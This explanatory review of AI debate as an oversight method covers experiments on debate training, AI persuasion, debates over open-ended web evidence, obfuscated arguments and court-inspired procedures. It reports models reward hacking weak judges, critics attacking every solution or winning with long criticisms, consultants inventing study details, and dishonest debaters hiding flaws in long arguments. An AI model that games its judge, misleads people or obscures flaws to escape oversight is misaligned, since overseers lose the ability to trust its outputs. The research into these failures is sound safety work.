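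Most of the improvement came from hearing a case for each answer, and rebuttal added little. Debates with one speech from each side, which leave no chance for rebuttal, were about as accurate as debates with two. This doesn't support the original hope that debaters would expose each other's mistakes. The result may be due more to the use of small models than to debate itself, since better debaters might write more useful rebuttals.

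### Better solutions and worse verdicts

By 2026, researchers were training debaters on mathematics with nothing hidden from the judge. These experiments pair a proposer with a critic, so "accuracy" can mean either how often the proposer's solution is right or how often the judge's verdict on it is right. A court mostly cares about the verdict, but a developer who trains models through debate may care more about the solutions, because the trained model will later produce them without any debate.

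Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy...*, found that training can make the proposer more accurate while making the judge less accurate. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer got better at mathematics, and did better than one trained without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every solution harshly.

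Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution. The critic therefore had no reason to admit that a solution was correct, and it also had the last word. Correct solutions became less likely to win, but they still gave the proposer its best chance. These are early results from a single training run for each setup, and Wells and colleagues admit that they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison.

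Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger version with a stronger model and harder problems. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without doing the task well. The proposer was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted on each solution eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

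Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the solutions stayed near their best level. At its best, the proposer trained with a critic got 74.7% of new problems right, against 72.6% for the one trained without. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak is probably more useful than the small two-point gain, because if nobody can check the answers, developers won't notice when a model starts to get worse or know when to stop training.

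This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic quickly learned to win almost every debate with long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Instructions didn't make the critic honest either. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the best case against every solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way because they received the same reward.

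The researchers also used the answer key to reward a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead trained the critic to give its own verdict, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. Judging solutions was therefore easier for it to learn than convincing the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes the condition that the critic know better than the judge, but that knowledge is of little use if the critic can't convey it.

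One more turn can help when the judge is weak. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, critics often won with false claims. Letting the proposer answer the critic improved both the verdicts and the solutions, although the proposer's replies also became more aggressive. Re-examination has a similar effect in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

It is less clear whether the critic has to improve along with the proposer. In preliminary tests by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic, so they consider training both essential. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. The results may differ because that project used different tasks and selected the best of many outputs instead of training the models. If its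 result holds more widely, a fixed but capable critic may be enough, and much of the benefit wouldn't come from both sides improving against each other.

Researchers noticed the exploitation because all of these tasks have answers they can check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when the questions are subjective, but they haven't tested any subjective questions.

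### AI systems persuading people

The judges in these training experiments were models, and people are probably open to persuasion in other ways. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. These results measure persuasion, not whether people reached the truth, and a system that can persuade people to correct their mistakes can presumably also mislead them.

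For debate, it matters more whether two equally persuasive systems leave people closer to the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden source to quote. The judges were members of the public, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

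The truth therefore seems to have had some advantage even without verified quotes. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it may have improved partly because it had more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues used debaters of only one skill level, so they can't say whether more persuasive debaters would have helped people more.

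Their results for model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models all started with far more right answers than the human judges, so the debaters had fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to talk them out of.

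## What changes when the evidence has no boundary?

A short story is an unusually well-defined body of evidence. It is finite, software can search all of it, and both debaters have read it. For many questions people might want an AI system's help with, such as whether a medicine works, there is no comparable text, so debaters have to use open-ended evidence like web pages, general knowledge or new experiments.

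Without a fixed source, software can still confirm that a quote appears on a particular web page, but the page may be wrong, and a debater may not cite a page at all. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reproduces a consultancy in which the consultant had no web sources and argued against a true claim, that men had been less likely than women to take precautions against the coronavirus. The consultant mentioned a study in a psychology journal. It said the study had over 2,000 participants when the judge, a language model, asked about its size, and said the study had allowed for other possible explanations when the judge asked about those. In a debate about a story, the judge could have asked for a quote from the text, but here the consultant cited no page for any of its claims, and the judge got the question wrong.

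When debaters search the web for evidence, an opponent may not have read what the other side found. An opponent who doesn't answer a claim may only have failed to find the right page. Software could send the opponent every page that a debater cites, but the opponent still wouldn't see the pages that the debater found and left out.

When evidence is open-ended, nobody can say when it is complete. Michael and colleagues deducted points from judges for each extra round, which gave the judges a reason to stop but didn't show them whether another round would have mattered. Open-ended evidence also changes over time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* dropped claims whose truth depended on the date, such as case counts, so that the correct answers would not change.

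### COVID-19 claims and web pages

In that experiment, GPT-4o argued both sides of 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each one against journal articles. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

The researchers wanted judges with strong opinions, so they surveyed 650 people and chose 68. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each procedure.

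| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges about equally. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptical ones, and only the 15-point difference was statistically significant. Dishonest consultants caused much of the loss in accuracy. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge started with the right answer and faced a consultant who argued for the wrong one. Only 40% of these judges still had the right answer at the end.

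This is probably the closest AI counterpart to Thibaut, Walker and Lind's finding that having two advocates reduces the influence of a fact-finder's expectations. However, a one-sided consultant is easier to outperform than the neutral presenter in their study.

The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy may also overstate debate's advantage. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then invited back 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best to judge the debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They knew little more about the claims, since accuracy before the sessions was almost the same, but careful judges might do better only once they have arguments to assess.

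### What a link lets the judge check

The debaters cited web pages that the judges could not access, so the judges had to rely on what the debaters wrote about them. Judges could learn from a link only who had supposedly published the evidence. That was of some use, because a judge may reasonably trust a public health agency more than an unknown website, but no software compared the debaters' words with the page. Some of the model judges even had instructions to count evidence as verified if it came with a link.

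The debaters hadn't read the full pages either. For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 search results and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts. They took care to keep the expansions accurate, but a debater who quoted one faithfully could still be repeating a sentence that was not on the page.

Checking the page would not always have helped. One debate concerned the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19, which the dataset labels false. The debater defending it cited British figures showing that 43% of male donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. The opponent accepted this but replied that antibody levels fall faster in men. The judge at first doubted the claim but ended up accepting it, complaining that the opponent had changed the subject. The links couldn't settle the dispute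 because the debaters disagreed about what the claim meant, while agreeing about what the studies had found.

In another debate, one debater found the flaw in the other side's argument using only what that side had said. The claim was that most people who recover from the coronavirus make antibodies. The debater arguing against it cited a study in which 94% of patients had more antibodies than uninfected people, and stressed the exceptions. The opponent pointed out that 94% is most patients, and the judge switched to the right answer.

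The debaters in this experiment drew on a pool of evidence that the researchers had put together, so the evidence did have a boundary, although the judges couldn't see it. The researchers also searched unreliable websites for misinformation, because ordinary searches mostly returned accurate pages. This probably gave the false side better material than it would have found on its own.

### Science debates without documents

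Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no documents, so Claude Opus 4.5 presumably argued from what it had learned in training. For one of the ten topics, supersonic passenger aircraft, judges had to say whether American policy in the 1970s had focused on exploratory research or had restricted an existing market. Someone who believed such aircraft had never flown would tend to choose the first answer, which is wrong. Judges gave an answer, read a debate with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and answered again.

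Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028), while consultancy brought no improvement. The five experiments with people produced 507 decisions, but the debate percentages correspond to only 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges. When they gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further, which is a little discouraging for having judges deliberate like a jury.

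Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which could explain the mixed results for weaker model judges. Many of these facts were probably in the models' training data.

One weakness is that the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. The two debaters were also copies of one model, so neither could produce a document the other had never seen. Neither this experiment nor the one on COVID-19 shows what happens when two debaters search the web separately.

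The 70% and 58% in these experiments are lower than the 84% and 88% that human judges reached in debates about hidden stories, but too much else differed to conclude that judges do worse when the evidence has no boundary. Judges of hidden stories started near fifty-fifty, while Carro and colleagues deliberately chose many judges who began with false beliefs. The debaters were different models or people, and many of the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had far more practice. The meaning of "right" also differed, because a story usually settles what happened in it, while a study of antibodies may not settle what "often" means.

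A fair test would use the same claims twice. In one version, both debaters would get the same fixed set of documents, and in the other, each would search the web freely.

### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The debates in both experiments were short, and long arguments create another difficulty. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that an equally capable opponent can't easily refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

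Suppose a quick test shows that a huge number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and argues in two steps, first that it has no factor below some value X, and second that it has none between X and the number's square root. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. But to say which step is false, the honest debater must know roughly where a factor lies, and finding that out may be far too hard.

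A dishonest debater can do something similar on almost any subject. Let F be the false claim. The debater picks another statement, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater then defends each of the two by splitting it in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. An opponent who challenges one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

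When people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics, dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest opponent can also claim that a sound argument has a wrong step but that they don't know which one. Almost every step in such a flawed argument is correct, as every step is in a sound one, so the judge learns very little when the opponent fails to find a flaw.

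A hidden story limits this tactic because each step has to fit the same text, and the honest debater can usually quote a passage that directly supports the right answer. When the evidence has no boundary, a dishonest debater can always bring in one more uncertain study to support the next step.

### Filing the whole case first

As a remedy, a reader of the work on obfuscated arguments suggested that each debater write out a complete argument before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and read the other's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from each other's arguments. The honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest one would have to quote the sentences that support the statement.

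This would turn open-ended material into a closed record. Software could check every quote against the written cases, each debater would have read the other's case, and neither could add a new step later. Rule 26 requires something similar of experts hired to testify in federal civil cases, who must normally give the other side a report before trial with every opinion they will express and their reasons for it. The rule also allows a second report that only rebuts the other side's expert. Debaters would need something like this too, because each will find studies in the other's case that it hadn't seen.

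One of the researchers agreed that the proposal works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it works only if the whole argument is short enough to write down. In complexity theory terms, this limits debate to the class MA, in which someone writes a proof of manageable length and a checker, who may use random numbers, verifies it. Debate as originally proposed was supposed to reach PSPACE, which is probably much larger.

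Filing the cases also sets a boundary only on the arguments, not on the evidence behind them. A debater can file a clear, complete case that rests on a bad study, and the software would confirm only that the debater had cited the study.

### How little of an argument the judge can get away with reading

Irving and colleagues hoped that a judge would need to follow only one branch of a very large argument. But this works only if a debater can find the weak branch, and their formal result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

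Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, kept that assumption and calculated how much the judge must read. Suppose the answer follows from a long calculation made of simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which one Bob named, looks up its inputs and output, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

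If there are s operations, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no item. For a calculation with 2²⁰ operations, or about a million, that is 20 bits to identify the operation and 3 to check it, so 23 in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same is broadly true of every problem that debate can settle efficiently, in the sense that the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

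This saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. Alice still writes down a million results, much as she would in a filed case, and Bob still has to find the wrong one, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate that doesn't require finding the false step. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If an obfuscated argument has a thousand steps, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all thousand steps hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't easily show that any one estimate is wrong.

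The same small doubts would also defeat an honest argument that depends on every one of a thousand steps, because the prover would have to convince the judge that a probability is 100% rather than 99.9%. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what the prover does.

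*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the stability condition but makes the opponent's job simpler. Suppose both sides accept that a statistical method is justified if most published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the method isn't in fact justified, the true share is at most a half, so at least a sixth of all the papers are ones she has described falsely. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she says are supportive, his chance of catching a false one is

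(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

After ten independent picks, he has about a 94% chance of having caught at least one, even if he doesn't know in advance which ones are false.

But suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the method. Then a single error would change the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he can show this, Alice loses.

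The number of debates also grows quickly if each paper's reliability needs a debate of its own. With four levels like this, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim in one debate is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so he would need about 770 debates for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking everything would take 99⁴, or about 96 million. The researchers prove that no protocol can do much better in general if it learns about human judgement only by asking people for verdicts. This is compatible with the 23 bits above, because that figure leaves out the work of searching for the error, which is counted here.

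The rule against sensitive arguments makes some decisions wrong. If 50 of the 99 papers support the method, Alice is right but still loses. Courts routinely accept arguments that depend on a single piece of evidence. A jury may decide whether the lumberyard is liable based on one email alone.

The example also depends on someone deciding which 99 papers make up the field, a boundary that open-ended evidence doesn't have. The formal version requires that people can easily verify that correct answers about the parts give the correct answer about the whole. A judge who can't tell whether Alice left 40 unfavourable papers off the list can't verify this. Random checks will expose false statements about the papers on her list but can't show that she left others out.

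### How courts close the evidence

The evidence in a lawsuit is also open-ended before trial. Courts close it in several ways, and debate designers could copy most of them.

The parties can agree that certain facts are true, so nobody needs to prove them. Under Rule 36, one side can also ask the other to admit a fact. An admission settles that fact for the case unless the court later allows the party to withdraw it. The lumberyard might admit the price and the delivery date, which would leave only the supposed cancellation in dispute. In a debate, each side could list its factual claims, and the judge could treat as settled any that the opponent accepts, which would leave more rounds for the claims still in dispute.

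The risk of relying on agreed facts depends on who is agreeing. A litigant who admits a damaging fact usually has a good reason to think it true. Two copies of one model may accept a false claim because both learned it in training, and the judge would hear no objection to it. People could check a random sample of the agreed facts to estimate how often this happens.

Courts can also accept a fact without evidence through judicial notice. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this for facts that are not reasonably in dispute, either because people in the area generally know them or because anyone can readily look them up in a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". For example, a court could take notice of the day of the week on which the lumberyard missed its delivery. A party can ask to be heard on whether notice is proper.

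A debate could have a list of reference works that the judge accepts without argument, such as official statistics or a standard table of physical constants. This takes little effort and is fairly safe, but it settles few of the questions that people dispute. It becomes dangerous if designers lengthen the list to cover more of them. In early 2020, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised healthy people against wearing masks, then reversed this advice in April. A judge that accepted the agency's guidance without argument would have given different answers a few weeks apart.

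The American Bar Association's model code of conduct prohibits judges from investigating the facts of a case independently, including by searching the internet. The reason is that the parties can't contest what they don't know the judge has read.

Not every judge accepts a strict version of this rule. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), a prisoner without a lawyer sued over when the prison gave him his acid reflux medicine. The medical evidence came from the defence. Judge Richard Posner read about the medicine on medical websites and discussed what he found in an opinion that revived the claim. Judge David Hamilton objected that an appeal court should not rely on its own research. Both had a point, because the websites probably helped the court understand the medicine better, but neither side had been able to respond to them.

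Banning the judge's own research could make verdicts in a debate less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did better with the article in front of them than with a debate about it, which is a good reason to let a judge read any web page it can understand. But a judge who searches alone may find misinformation that no debater gets to correct. A reasonable compromise would let the judge look things up, provided both debaters see the page and can reply before the verdict. This adds a round but keeps some of the benefit of both arrangements.

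Courts also eventually close cases for good. After a federal civil judgment, a party that finds new evidence can normally ask the court to reopen the case only within a year, and only if it could not have found the evidence in time with reasonable diligence. Courts accept that some wrong verdicts will stand, because witnesses' memories fade and people need to be able to rely on judgments.

A debate could also have a deadline for evidence. Its designers should set the deadline before the argument ends, or a debater could produce a new document in the last turn, when nobody can answer it. Designers have less reason than courts to be strict about reopening a verdict, because AI debaters, unlike litigants, don't have lives to rearrange around the result. If the verdict supports a medical recommendation, the designers could run the debate again when an important new study appears.

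Training is different because the verdict becomes a reward that changes the model, and correcting the verdict later doesn't easily undo the change. If verdicts are easy to reopen, debaters might also learn to save evidence for a second attempt. The courts' test of reasonable diligence guards against that, and a log of each debater's searches would make the test easier to apply by showing whether the debater already had the evidence.

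### Narrowing the disagreement first

Courts sometimes ask opposing experts to narrow their disagreements before trial. In England, a court can order them to discuss the case and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't, and why. The experts' agreement doesn't bind the parties unless the parties accept it.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI systems that goes further. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

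The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. In their version of debate, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

| What the judge gets | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from two consultants | 57.0% |
| A discussion that aims to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

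Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two models' answers, which would have been right half the time because one of the models was always right. The discussion did much better, but a judge who always followed the stronger model would have been right 64.6% of the time. The judge may not know which model is stronger, though it could often find out by testing them on questions with known answers.

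The discussion also leaves the judge almost nothing to decide. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues counted. Most of the errors must therefore come from what they call agreement traps, in which the model that was right switches to the other's wrong answer. Judges that were better at the questions gained nothing from the new procedure and did slightly better with debate.

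Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. This is a large assumption, because Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems that nobody has reason to trust. Two models that prefer the same wrong answer could agree quickly and give the judge no sign of the error.

A more cautious use of the idea would follow the English arrangement. The two models could first write down what they agree on and identify the crux, then debate it, with each side still rewarded for winning. The judge would have a smaller question to decide, and the debaters would have less room for a long, obfuscated argument. But someone would still need to check a sample of the agreed points, because a judge who accepts 605 of 607 agreements is not checking them.
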